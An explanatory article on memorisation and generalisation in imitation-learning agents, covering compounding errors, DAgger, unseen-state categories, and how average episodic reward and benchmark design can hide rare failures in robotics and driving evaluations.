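# Memorisation and generalisation in imitation-learning agents, and what average episodic reward hides

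## Imitation learning and what counts as an unseen state

Imitation learning is a family of methods that train an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, from recordings of an expert doing the task. The expert may be a person or another program, and the agent receives no score while it learns. Engineers use imitation when showing a behaviour is easier than writing a numerical reward for it. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give robotic grasping as an example of this, and list self-driving cars, helicopter flight and game play among the applications.

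### A robot on twenty-five tiles

In a simple example, a robot starts on the bottom-left tile of a five-by-five grid and has to reach a charging dock on the top-right tile. The *state* is everything about the world that affects what happens next, which here is the tile the robot is on. A real robot usually gets an *observation* instead, such as a camera image, which may leave out part of the state. An *action* is what the robot does in one time step: move left, right, up or down. A *policy* is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, and the *horizon*, T, is its length in steps.

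The *reward* is a number that the environment gives at each step, such as 1 when the robot reaches the dock and 0 otherwise. Evaluators commonly compute the average episodic reward (AER) by adding up the reward in each test episode and averaging the totals. Gavenski, Meneguzzi and Rodrigues (2026) object in *Beyond Mimicry* that this averaging hides critical failures. The success rate is the share of test episodes in which the robot reaches the dock. The *context* is everything that stays fixed during an episode but may differ in the next, such as the position of the walls.

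A *demonstration* is a recording of an expert's episode, with each state and the action the expert took in it. Roboticists use the word this way when they speak of "200 demonstrations", but *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2024) uses it for a single state-action pair and calls the recording a trajectory.

Suppose the expert steers the robot right along the bottom row and then up the right-hand column to the dock. The recording contains eight actions, one for each of eight tiles. It has no action for the other sixteen tiles, not counting the dock. If the expert always takes the same route, a hundred more recordings will not cover any new tiles.

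The simplest way to learn from such data is *behavioural cloning*, which treats the recording as a set of questions with answers. Write D for all the recorded pairs of state s and action a, and π_θ for a policy with adjustable parameters θ. Training looks for the θ that minimises

Σ over (s, a) in D of ℓ(a, π_θ(s))

where ℓ is a loss, a number that grows as the policy's action departs from the expert's. For policies that output probabilities, the usual loss is −log π_θ(a | s), the "log loss", which is large when the policy gave the expert's action a small probability.

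The sum runs over only the expert's states. In the example, any policy that goes right on the bottom row and up in the right-hand column has zero loss, whatever it does elsewhere. With four actions and sixteen free tiles, there are 4^16 such policies, about 4.3 billion, and the data give no basis for choosing among them. Which one training produces depends on the model and the training procedure. More generally, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) state in *Learning When to Stop* that if the states the expert meets at test time do not overlap with the recorded ones, even infinite demonstrations cannot determine the right actions there.

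### How one mistake becomes many

None of this would matter much if the robot stayed on the eight tiles. In ordinary supervised learning, the inputs do more or less stay familiar, because mislabelling one photograph does not change the next. But a robot's action determines which state it faces next. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that this lets errors compound, with a bound on the damage that grows with the square of the horizon.

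*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives an informal derivation that needs only arithmetic. Let ε be the chance per step that the cloned policy departs from the expert's action, measured in states the expert visits. Let each bad step incur a loss of 1, and assume the worst case, in which every step after the robot's first mistake is also bad until the episode ends.

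- A mistake at step 1 has probability ε and costs all T steps.
- A first mistake at step 2 has probability ε(1 − ε) and costs T − 1.
- A first mistake at step t has probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and costs T − t + 1.

None of these probabilities exceeds ε, so the expected cost is at most

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1)/2

which is on the order of T²ε. (It cannot exceed T either, since there are only T steps to lose.)

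With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the expected loss is about 4.9 steps. If each mistake affected only the step where it occurred, the loss would be 0.1. Doubling the horizon to 200 raises the expected loss to about 18.8, nearly four times as much. An evaluator who looked only at prediction error on held-out demonstrations would see 99.9% agreement in both cases. This is why the survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends full-task runs alongside validation loss.

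The bound depends mostly on the assumption about recovery. A policy that happens to act sensibly off the expert's path accumulates far less error than T²ε, so the formula should be read as an upper bound rather than a prediction.

### Asking the expert again

One remedy is to collect the expert's advice in the states the learner reaches. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed an algorithm for this called DAgger (dataset aggregation). DAgger trains a first policy on the demonstrations and lets it run. The expert then labels each state the policy reached with the action they would have taken there. DAgger adds these labelled states to the data, retrains on everything collected so far, and repeats.

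The gain comes partly from measuring the error rate ε on states the policy itself visits, so the expected number of mistakes in an episode is Tε, including those in unfamiliar states. It also comes from counting, for each mistake, only what the expert would lose by taking over right after it. If u is the largest such loss, the total extra loss is at most about uTε. On the tiles, a wrong step adds at most two moves however long the episode runs, so u is 2 and the bound is linear in T. For a robot at the top of a staircase, u may be as large as T, which makes the bound T²ε again.

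The guarantee also requires an expert who is available for questions throughout training and a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. At least one policy must also do well across all the states collected, because ε here is the error of the best single policy on those states.

Experiments by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell show the mechanism more clearly than the bound does. In a kart-racing game on a track floating in space, a policy cloned from a human driver kept falling off. More laps of expert driving did not help, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the policy never fell off. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the data contained no examples of Mario pressed against one. The cloned policy often ended up in that position and stayed there.

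### What later theory changed

Rajaraman and colleagues asked whether the T² factor comes from behavioural cloning or from the problem itself. For tasks with a finite set of states, they proved that no learner can avoid it without further assumptions, even one that can query the expert during training. DAgger's advantage depends on u being small, which their worst case does not guarantee. They also noticed that behavioural cloning, given one expert recording, makes no errors on the example Ross and Bagnell had used to show that T²ε is attainable. The example proves that a policy with error rate ε can perform that badly, but not that cloning would produce such a policy.

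Foster and colleagues pushed the revision further. The older analyses allowed a separate rule for every time step, whereas nearly everyone in practice trains one network and uses it at every step. Suppose that the expert always takes the same action in a given state, that the set of candidate policies Π contains the expert's own, and that training uses the log loss. Then with n demonstrations the shortfall in reward is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

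8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the largest total reward an episode can give. If every step can pay up to 1, R is at most T and the cost is linear in T. If R is fixed, as when only reaching the dock pays, T drops out altogether (provided that the size of Π does not grow with T). The proof turns on counting whole episodes in place of steps. Policy and expert pass through identical states until they first disagree, so the chance of at least one disagreement is the same whichever of them is driving.

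This changes how many demonstrations cloning needs, but the earlier inequality still holds, and a policy with a *measured* per-step error of ε can still lose on the order of T²ε. The comparison with DAgger also depends on whether one counts recorded trajectories or labelled states. Foster and colleagues count trajectories and find no general advantage in querying the expert when the steps share one network. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) counts individual labelled states and finds that querying does better whenever mistakes are easy to recover from.

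The assumption that Π contains the expert's policy is strong. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that when it fails, log-loss training again gets worse as the horizon grows. Experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) are consistent with this. Cloning got markedly worse over longer horizons and DAgger less so, and a model unable to represent the expert seemed a more likely cause than a shortage of data.

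Imitation can fail more severely when robots output continuous quantities, such as joint movements. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) construct tasks in which disturbances die out by themselves and the expert is smooth and predictable. The error of any smooth, deterministic imitator still grows exponentially with the horizon in these tasks. Expert data that cover the states widely enough prevent this growth, and more complicated policies may too, including those that commit to several actions before observing the state again.

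How much compounding errors matter in practice seems to depend on the amount of data. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) varied the number of demonstrations in a simulated furniture-assembly task. With 100 demonstrations, compounding errors were serious enough that the policy did best by executing four actions between observations. With 200 to 1,000, they made only a modest difference to the best number of actions. This result comes from one task, and the measure of compounding errors is indirect.

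All the favourable guarantees also assume that the test environment behaves like the training one. Goel and colleagues drop that assumption and let the policy stop. Their method compares several policies that all fit the demonstrations and stops at the first state where they disagree. On the tiles, that state could be the first one off the recorded route.

### Three kinds of state, and a distance

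An evaluator therefore needs a vocabulary for where the policy is. The most useful one comes from reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error from reward. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divide states by how an agent could get to them from the permitted starting states:

| Kind of state | Definition | Good performance there |
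|---|---|---|
| On-policy | The trained agent reaches it, with more than negligible probability, by following its own policy | Repetition |
| Off-policy | Some other policy would reach it, but this agent's does not | Interpolation |
| Unreachable | No policy reaches it from the permitted starts, though the rules of the environment still cover it | Extrapolation |

Their illustration is a grid in which the agent moves one column to the right at every step. It can never reach the upper-left corner from its fixed start, but it could begin there and still reach the goal. An unreachable state can therefore be a sensible one to test, whereas random pixels would not be a fair test. When Witty and colleagues made small changes of this sort to an Atari game, trained agents often did badly.

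They insist on the third category because an agent that keeps a table with one entry per state could, with enough exploration, visit every reachable state and fill in every entry correctly. It would then pass any test on on-policy and off-policy states, yet few people would say it generalises. Similarly, an imitation-learning agent whose demonstrations cover all 24 tiles outside the dock can act without error by lookup alone.

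The scheme is incomplete for an imitation policy because it classifies states by the agent's behaviour, without reference to the demonstrations. If a cloned robot always turns upward one column too early, the tiles it then crosses count as on-policy, even though no expert ever stood on them. Every tile on the floor is reachable, so "off-policy" can describe both a tile next to the demonstrated route and the corner four moves away from it. The evaluator therefore also has to measure each state's distance from the nearest demonstrated state.

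Whether a state counts as unseen depends on how one measures its distance from the training states. Two tiles on either side of a wall are neighbours on the map but may be ten moves apart for the robot. Hardly any two camera images match exactly, so nearly every state is "unseen" in the strict sense, and the term is of little use without a distance threshold. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) measure distance between images in the compressed representation of a trained encoder, and flag an image that lies too far from all the training images. For contexts that can be written as a list of properties, Gavenski and colleagues recommend counting edits. For example, changing the blocks *red, blue, green* to *red, yellow, green* takes one deletion and one insertion.

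### Memorisation and generalisation

For testing, it is safer to define memorisation and generalisation by an agent's behaviour than by what might be happening inside its network. An agent *memorises* when it matches the current state to a demonstrated one and repeats the stored action, whether or not that action suits the current state. It *generalises* when it produces a suitable action in an unseen state, including states where no stored action would work. Gavenski and colleagues draw much the same distinction between "mimicry", which retrieves the most similar demonstrated state and replays its action, and "adaptive behaviour", which generates new responses that serve the same purpose as the old ones.

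On these definitions, memorisation and generalisation overlap. If the robot is one tile above the bottom row, near the left, the closest demonstrated tile is the one beneath it, where the expert went right. Going right is also correct here, so a robot that looks up the expert's action does the same thing as one that has learned to navigate the floor. If there is a wall immediately to the robot's right, lookup drives it into the wall until time runs out. In a layout where the only way to the dock begins with a step left or down, no stored action would work, because the expert never went left or down.

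A policy can also fall between the extremes. It might copy one stored movement, blend two neighbouring ones, or join familiar pieces in an order no expert used. A toy problem from He and colleagues shows the shift from memorisation to generalisation in a large generative model trained on points from the outline of a star. The model reproduced its training points when it had 20 of them and filled in the outline when it had 100,000. Gavenski and colleagues point out that a single episode can also mix the two, since an agent may start somewhere new, reach familiar states and recall every action from then on.

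A policy that relies on recall can still perform well. He et al. argue that diffusion policies, which produce a robot's movements by repeatedly removing noise from random numbers, mostly replay training actions when demonstrations are few, and that this helps explain why they work. The robot observes its surroundings again after each short sequence of actions and retrieves a new one, so a stored sequence only has to be good enough until the next observation. Their score for recall deliberately ignores whether the recalled action was good. Recall may be enough for a robot that always starts from the same tile on the same floor. It does harm where the nearest stored action is wrong, and a test that never puts the robot in such a state cannot distinguish a policy that recalls from one that generalises.

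## What average episodic reward leaves out

Published tests of imitation policies usually report the average episodic reward (AER) over 10 or 100 episodes, with its standard deviation. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Gavenski and colleagues argue that an agent can score well on this average by recalling most trajectories perfectly while failing in new situations, but they don't test this with an experiment. Their earlier survey claimed that averaging over enough episodes solves the problem of untested generalisation. Each view is right about only some failures.

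### The average as a weighted sum

Let c stand for everything the test procedure fixes at the start of an episode, meaning both the context and the starting state. The procedure draws c with probability p(c), and V(c) is the total reward the policy can expect from there. The AER is then an estimate of

J = Σ over c of p(c) × V(c)

Average episodic reward weights the policy's expected reward in each context by that context's share of the test, which the evaluator chooses. If episodic rewards range from 0 to 1 and the policy fails completely in contexts that make up 1% of the test, those failures lower the average by at most 0.01.

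In *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues (2022) applied the same weighted sum to reinforcement learning and showed how much the weights matter. They tested six methods of controlling traffic lights, which researchers had often compared on a handful of intersections, on 164 intersections from Salt Lake City, weighting each by how common its type is. One learned method, IPPO, had a normalised delay (lower is better) of 0.84 on a single intersection in Ingolstadt. Over the whole Salt Lake City set, its delay was 1.7, the worst of the six, and a tuned fixed timer beat all four learned controllers. The researchers trained a new controller for each intersection, so their result concerns training methods rather than one policy's ability to generalise.

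Average episodic reward can hide a failure in three ways, which need different remedies. The test may include the failure but average it with successes, or it may never sample the context in which the policy fails. An episode may also start in an unseen state but reach familiar ones so quickly that its success is weak evidence of how the policy handles unseen states.

### Failures that the test did sample

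Gavenski and colleagues describe an agent with 90% accuracy that might be replaying trajectories in familiar contexts and failing badly in new ones, or might be competent everywhere and occasionally slip. To construct a simple pair of such agents, suppose that the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and that 95% of test episodes have familiar starts. Policy A always succeeds from a familiar start and always fails from a novel one. Policy B succeeds 95% of the time wherever it starts.

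| | Familiar starts | Novel starts | AER, 5% novel | AER, 40% novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Policy B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

If a share q of starts are novel, A's average reward is 1 − q, so A looks like the better policy in any test with fewer than 5% novel starts.

The standard deviation does not distinguish the two policies. Both score 1 in 95% of episodes and 0 in the other 5%, so both have a standard deviation of 0.22, and even a complete list of episode totals would look the same. (If B instead earned 0.95 in every episode, its standard deviation would be zero.) In published results too, the average and standard deviation can add almost nothing to the success rate. *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning* (Gavenski and Rodrigues, 2025) reports an AER of −2.11 ± 2.41 for behavioural cloning at a 37% success rate in its mazes, and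 payoffs of 1 for arriving and −4 for never arriving would give almost exactly those figures.

Labelling each episode with how it started makes it possible to tell A from B. In a test of 100 episodes, about five will begin from novel starts. A fails all five, while B has about a one in three million chance of doing so. The claim in *Beyond Mimicry* is therefore true of the average but, if the labels were kept, not of the data behind it. The evaluator should also choose the groups before running the test, because 100 episodes can be grouped in many ways and some group will look terrible by chance.

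Tests with ten episodes, the other common size, are much weaker because about 60% of them contain no novel start, and A scores a perfect 1 on those.

### Failures that the test never draws

Suppose now that a policy earns 1 in a normal episode and −1,000 in a disaster, which happens with probability 0.001. Its expected return is

0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−1,000) = −0.001

or about zero. The chance that 100 episodes contain no disaster is 0.999^100, which is 90.5%. In nine tests out of ten, then, the evaluator reports an AER of exactly 1 with a standard deviation of zero. Another 9% of tests contain one disaster and give an AER of −9.01. The remaining few contain more than one and come out lower still. No test of this size can produce a result anywhere near the true mean. The AER is still an unbiased estimate, in the sense that the average over a great many such tests would be right, but that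 is little comfort to someone who runs one.

Labels are useless here because there is no failed episode to label. Running more episodes helps, but the evaluator would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing the disaster at least once.

If p(c) is zero, running more episodes doesn't help either. The robot on the tiles may drive into any wall that blocks its stored route, but if no test floor has such a wall, its score will be as good after 100 million episodes as after 100. The median, the minimum and any other statistic computed from those episodes would not show the failure either. Running enough episodes can deal with contexts that are rare in the test, but the 2024 survey's optimism fails when contexts are missing from the test. Such gaps seem to be common. In the standard benchmarks that Gavenski and Rodrigues checked, most starting states were very close to those in the training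 data.

Unusual and difficult situations can be very rare in real driving. *WOD-E2E* (2025) describes how Waymo, the driverless-car company, searched its driving data for them. An automated filter kept 0.1% of the data, or 6,888 miles, and manual review reduced this to about 0.03%. If each episode of a randomly drawn test had a 0.03% chance of containing such a situation, 97% of 100-episode tests would contain none.

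To address this, Waymo deliberately collected these situations. This raises p(c) for the difficult contexts, which makes the failures visible. But the average over the new test no longer estimates performance in ordinary driving, so an evaluator who wants to measure performance in both difficult and ordinary driving has to report a separate result for each.

### Episodes that soon return to familiar states

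Suppose the robot starts in the middle row of its five-by-five floor, one tile to the left of the right-hand column. No expert ever visited that tile, so it is strictly an unseen starting state. If the robot moves right, it joins the demonstrated route, and two recorded moves up take it to the dock. The evaluator counts this as a success from an unseen start, but the robot made only one of its three decisions in an unseen state. A policy that always moves right when it is off the route would also have passed.

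The share of decisions an agent makes in unseen states shrinks as episodes get longer. If a robot takes five steps to reach states it saw in training and the episode lasts 200 steps, it makes only 2.5% of its decisions in unseen states. When the environment gives a reward only for reaching the goal, the reward does not distinguish those decisions from the rest.

Gavenski and colleagues warn that agents can take this shortcut in the simple environments that dominate the literature, such as balancing a pole on a cart. They add that agents can also take it in a Google suite of simulations that was supposed to offer more varied starting positions.

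Such a success shows that the policy can find its way back, a skill the kart-racing policy lacked before DAgger training. But finding the way back from one tile doesn't show whether the policy can succeed from a start where a wall blocks the way, or on a floor where the old route no longer leads to the dock. On this point, the complaint in *Beyond Mimicry* applies to the success rate as much as to the AER. Labelling episodes by their starting state makes the problem worse, because the label "unseen start" is accurate but misleading. To detect the problem, the evaluator has to log the distance to the nearest demonstrated state at every step and report how long each episode stayed beyond the chosen threshold.

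### Driving results by difficulty

This arithmetic doesn't show whether real policies behave like A or like B. Driving is the best place to look, because researchers there have started to break down their results. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) makes the general complaint that planners can quickly score near or above the human level in simulation while dangerous failures in rare situations go undetected.

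In a large early example from Waymo, *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) trained policies on more than 100,000 miles of expert driving in San Francisco and tested them in simulation on ten-second segments. A segment counted as a failure if the car hit something or left the road. To grade difficulty, they trained a separate model to predict whether one of Waymo's own planners would have a collision or near miss on a segment. Policies trained on the full dataset had the following failure rates, in per cent.

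| Policy | All segments | Hardest 50% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 4.35 | 5.14 | 6.72 | 9.74 |
| MGAIL (imitation with practice in simulation) | 2.48 | 3.40 | 4.22 | 7.28 |
| SAC (reinforcement learning only) | 6.66 | 4.12 | 4.64 | 5.29 |
| BC-SAC (cloning plus reinforcement learning) | 3.35 | 2.64 | 2.88 | 3.72 |

Behavioural cloning fails less often than pure reinforcement learning on the full test set but more often on the hardest 1%. MGAIL has the lowest overall failure rate of the four methods, but on the hardest segments it fails about twice as often as BC-SAC. The policy with the lowest overall failure rate is therefore not the one that fails least on the hardest segments.

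The overall failure rate is insensitive to changes on the hardest segments because they have so little weight in the sum. Taken at face value, the hardest 1% of segments contribute 0.01 × 9.74, or about 0.1 percentage points, to the 4.35% failure rate of behavioural cloning. Halving those failures would lower the overall rate by only 0.05 points. The standard deviation between training runs was 0.27 points, so a reader of the first column would not notice the improvement or its later loss.

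The table has several limitations. Lu and colleagues drew the three harder test sets from a separate dataset, recorded at a different time, so those sets are not strictly subsets of the first. If they were, pure reinforcement learning would have to fail on about 9% of the easier half to reach its overall failure rate of 6.66%. That is possible for a policy that swerves and brakes unnaturally, but the difference in data may explain some of it. The same policy covered only 78% of the expert's distance, against 99% for cloning, so it may avoid some accidents by making slower progress. The other cars in the simulation replay their recorded movements and do not react, and in 15 of 40 sampled BC-SAC failures, a replayed car ran into the policy's car. The difficulty score is a proxy for rarity, and a hard segment need not contain any unseen state. The table is good evidence that averages hide weakness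 in rare and hard cases, but not that memorisation caused the weakness.

A newer result shows the same thing inside a single policy. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model, by training it on human driving and then on corrections in states the policy itself had reached. They tested it in 433 simulated scenes reconstructed from real roads. A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays four metres or more from its route. Otherwise it scores up to 1, depending on progress. The mean score was 0.907.

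Very few scenes scored near the average reward. The policy lost about 40 points in total, about 35 of them in 35 scenes that scored zero, so the typical scene went almost perfectly and about one in twelve failed completely. Half of all the lost points came from the 80 scenes with turns. Left turns scored 0.72, while lane following in towns and highway cruising both scored 0.96.

Training on the policy's own states raised the mean score from 0.77 to 0.91, a large gain by the standards of the field, but the number of scenes in which the car drove into something in front of it stayed at 15. The whole improvement came from steering. The corrections covered only steering, and a separate rule inherited from openpilot still handled most of the braking. Gao and colleagues used these 433 scenes to choose their training recipe, so 0.907 is probably slightly too high, but that would not explain why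 collisions did not fall. They found the pattern by tagging each scene using the human driver's log and the map, which did not require a new test.

Rankings can also reverse between policies that learned from human driving. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, list scores on HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator with four levels of difficulty. A planner called UniAD averages 32.7 and another called LTF averages 23.7. On the "extreme" level, UniAD scores 6.6 and LTF 25.9. Rowe and colleagues' own planner, which trained without human trajectories, has the best average in the comparison at 38.5. On the extreme level it scores 21.6, well below the 32.5 of a planner with the same architecture that learned from human drivers. (The labels should not be taken too literally, since LTF does better on "extreme" scenes than on "medium" or "hard" ones.)

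The closest real counterpart to policies A and B is in *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), which introduces 100 pairs of routes in the driving simulator CARLA. One route in each pair contains a situation familiar from CARLA's standard scenarios. The other has the same location and traffic with one thing changed, such as an unfamiliar obstacle or an animal in place of a pedestrian. On the familiar routes, the planner PlanT 2.0 succeeded 85.0% of the time and TransFuser++ 78.5%. On the altered routes, TransFuser++ did better, succeeding 61.1% of the time to PlanT 2.0's 58.0%.

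If a share q of the routes in a mixed test is altered, PlanT has the higher average until 6.5 × (1 − q) equals 3.1 × q, at about q = 0.68. More than two thirds of the routes would have to be altered before TransFuser++ came out ahead. The order therefore does reverse, but at a much larger share than the 5% in the invented example, and for most mixes the policy with the higher average is the one that succeeds more often.

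An average over many kinds of change can hide complete failure on one of them. Across all seven learned models, the combined score (the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate) fell by 16.3% on average. But when Gerstenecker and colleagues put a large wall across the road, usually with a picture of a road printed on it, the four strongest models fell from around 100 to zero. A rule-based expert with full access to the simulator's state completed 95% of the altered routes, so most of them were solvable.

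### When the average is the right number

The theory of choice under risk supports using the average. If the total reward G correctly measures how good or bad every possible episode is, someone who chooses consistently between gambles should prefer the policy with the higher expected G. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) identifies expected G with expected utility. On this view, it is fine for many good episodes to outweigh a bad one. An evaluator who looked only at the worst case could reject a policy for causing one accident even though it prevents a hundred.

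The defence is sound, but it has two conditions. The evaluation distribution must match the contexts in which people will use the policy, and the reward must price disasters correctly. (The test must also be large enough to estimate the expectation, as the example with the disaster showed.)

Knox and colleagues offer a way to check the price. Compare a car that stays parked with a car that sets off and either arrives or crashes, and find the crash probability x at which the reward makes the two equally good:

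G(parked) = (1 − x) × G(arrives) + x × G(crashes)

With rewards of 0 for staying parked, 1 for arriving and −1,000 for crashing, x is 1/1,001. The policy from the earlier example crashes at almost exactly this rate, so its true mean of about zero meant that the car did no better than one that stayed parked. If each trip is 10 kilometres long, the break-even point is roughly one crash every 10,000 kilometres. Anyone who finds that too frequent is disagreeing with the size of the crash penalty rather than with averaging.

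Knox and colleagues applied this check to nine reward functions from papers on reinforcement learning for driving, one of them for a racing game. Seven gave a higher total to a drive that crashes halfway than to a car that stays parked. Even under the strictest of the nine, a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as the researchers' estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 would count as acceptable. These functions were designed for training, where a harsh penalty can teach an agent never to move. But many imitation benchmarks come from reinforcement learning, as Gavenski and Rodrigues point out, and evaluators who borrow an environment usually borrow its reward too.

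Many reward functions also include terms for things that are not goals in themselves. In 13 of the 19 publications that Knox and colleagues reviewed, the reward included hints about how to drive, such as a bonus for staying near the centre of the lane. The average then mixes driving outcomes with driving style, and a policy can raise it without arriving more often or crashing less. Knox and colleagues recommend defining the hints separately from the rest of the reward and reporting both totals.

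A simple score also has problems with how it weights failures. In the test that Gao and colleagues used, a collision and a four-metre departure from the route both score zero, so a policy could have ten more collisions and ten fewer departures without changing the mean. There may be no single correct weighting, since passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators have different interests in how a car drives.

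Failures of the matching-contexts condition are easier to correct. An evaluator often cannot know how many novel starts a policy will meet in use, but can publish V(c) for each group of contexts and let the people who deploy the policy supply p(c). For policies A and B, this means reporting two averages each instead of one. A buyer who expects 40% novel starts can then calculate an overall average of 0.60 for A and 0.95 for B without running more episodes. This does not help with groups the test never sampled, because their V(c) is unknown.

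## Checking whether replay or lookup already solves the benchmark

Two simple baselines can show whether a benchmark requires a trained policy. It makes sense to run them before any other test because they take little effort and need only the demonstrations and the test environment. The *replay baseline* executes a recorded sequence of actions regardless of the state. The *nearest-neighbour baseline*, or lookup, finds the most similar demonstrated state at each step and copies the expert's action from it. If either scores about as well as the expert, a high score on that benchmark is not evidence that a policy generalises.

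### Replaying one recorded episode

1. Save the actions of one successful expert episode.
2. Restore the state in which that episode began, play the actions back, and check that they succeed again.
3. Draw new starting states the way the benchmark does, and play back the same actions from each.
4. Compare the average reward or success rate with the expert's and the trained policy's on the same starts.

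On the five-by-five floor, the recording is four moves right and four moves up. If there are no walls inside the floor, these eight moves reach the dock from any other tile, because the outer wall stops the robot from overshooting. Sixteen of those starting tiles are unseen states, and a robot replaying the recording with its camera covered would succeed from all of them.

Gavenski and Rodrigues found that replaying an expert's actions can solve MountainCar, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They recorded an expert episode with a reported reward of −106.45 and replayed its actions in 100 new episodes. The replays averaged −104.87, with a standard deviation of 0.86, which is above the −110 at which the task counts as solved. The usual version deducts one point per step, so a single episode's total would be a whole number and −106.45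 is probably an average. Gavenski and Rodrigues report that replay also came close to the expert in CartPole, the pole-balancing task.

Step 2 is a control, and it matters most when a robot handles objects. *DexArena* (2026), a benchmark for robot hands, restored the exact start of 4,112 successful demonstrations and replayed each one in the same simulator. Only 78% succeeded again. The rate was 98% for opening and closing things, 65% for insertion and assembly, and 38% for scooping up a tomato. Contact seems to magnify tiny differences in the simulation. If the tomato recordings also succeeded 38% of the time from new starts, the new starts would not explain the failures.

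Replay can still work well on tasks with objects. LIBERO is a widely used simulated benchmark in which a robot arm carries out written instructions. In *Keep the Effect, Drop the Actor* (2026), recorded actions replayed from their own starting states succeeded in 87 of 90 trials across three LIBERO tasks. Actions from a different episode of the same task succeeded in 26 of 30 trials on one task and 23 of 30 on another. The paper's proposed method succeeded in 21 and 12, respectively. The paper's explanation is that episodes of one task are nearly identical, with a median difference of 1.7 cm.

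*SynthDemo-RL* (2026) reports that, in the three groups of LIBERO tasks it covers, none of the demonstrations' starting states coincides with an official test start, though both come from the same distribution. These test starts are therefore strictly unseen, but they may still be only a couple of centimetres from recorded ones.

### Random repetition of actions in Atari games

Reinforcement-learning researchers ran into this problem with the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games for testing agents. Each game always began in the same state, and the same actions always had the same outcome, so an agent could memorise a good sequence and ignore the screen. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes an algorithm that exploits this, called the Brute. The Brute keeps a tree of everything it has tried and follows the best path found so far, occasionally inserting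 a random action to look for a better path. Bellemare and colleagues reported in 2015 that it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

The remedy was "sticky actions", where at each step the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of executing the new one with probability 0.25. The scores below are for two of the five games tested. Sarsa here uses hand-designed features, and DQN uses a neural network.

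| Agent | Asterix, deterministic | Asterix, sticky | Space Invaders, deterministic | Space Invaders, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Brute | 6,909 | 308 | 1,432 | 148 |
| Sarsa | 4,173 | 3,411 | 723 | 583 |
| DQN | 3,501 | 3,123 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost about 96% of its score in Asterix and 90% in Space Invaders, while neither of the other agents lost more than 20% in either game. Each agent learned from scratch in each version, so the table compares learning methods rather than the performance of one trained agent under two conditions. The Brute could also lose badly in deterministic games, scoring 1.1 in Freeway against DQN's 32.2.

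Varying the starting state alone does not rule out memorised sequences. Researchers have tried making the agent wait a random number of steps or start partway through a human's game, but methods like the Brute still did well because everything after the start remained deterministic.

Sticky actions expose an agent that ignores the state, but they hinder lookup much less. After an unwanted repeat, a lookup policy retrieves another action based on the state it has reached. A benchmark on which replay fails therefore still needs a lookup baseline.

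### Copying the action from the nearest state

1. Store every demonstrated state s_i with the expert's action a_i.
2. At each step of a test episode, compute the distance d(s, s_i) from the current state s to every stored state.
3. Execute the action stored with the nearest one, observe the new state, and search again.
4. Score the results on the benchmark's own test starts.

Gavenski and Rodrigues tested lookup in Hopper, where a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward. Lookup had an average return of 3530.2 (standard deviation 15.6), compared with 3536.4 (standard deviation 9.6) for the expert. An imitation policy that matched the expert would therefore beat lookup by only about 6 points, or 0.2% of the expert's return.

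Even a perfect copy of the expert would have an advantage that is hard to detect. With ten test episodes each, the standard error of the difference between the two averages would be about 5.8 points, almost as large as the difference. With 100 episodes each, the standard error would fall to about 1.8 points and the difference would be detectable, though it would still be 0.2%.

Gavenski and Rodrigues also measured how far 100,000 new starting states lay from the training data. They used the Manhattan distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the numbers that describe two states.

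| Environment | Distance (± standard deviation) | Distance per feature |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 0.0021 ± 0.0016 | 0.0010 |
| CartPole | 0.0380 ± 0.0204 | 0.0095 |
| Hopper | 2.3931 ± 0.0091 | 0.2175 |
| Walker-2D | 5.4045 ± 0.0117 | 0.3179 |
| HalfCheetah | 12.5915 ± 0.3289 | 0.7406 |

The conclusion that most starts lie close to the training data is easy to accept for MountainCar and CartPole. The other average distances are hard to interpret because they mix angles with velocities and are given without a reference distance, such as how far the robot moves in one step. The standard deviations are more informative. In Hopper, 100,000 starts lay an average of 2.39 from the data, with a standard deviation of 0.01, which suggests that they barely differed from one another. In DeepMind's version of Hopper, the average is 3.56 and the standard deviation is 0.50, so those starts seem to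 vary more.

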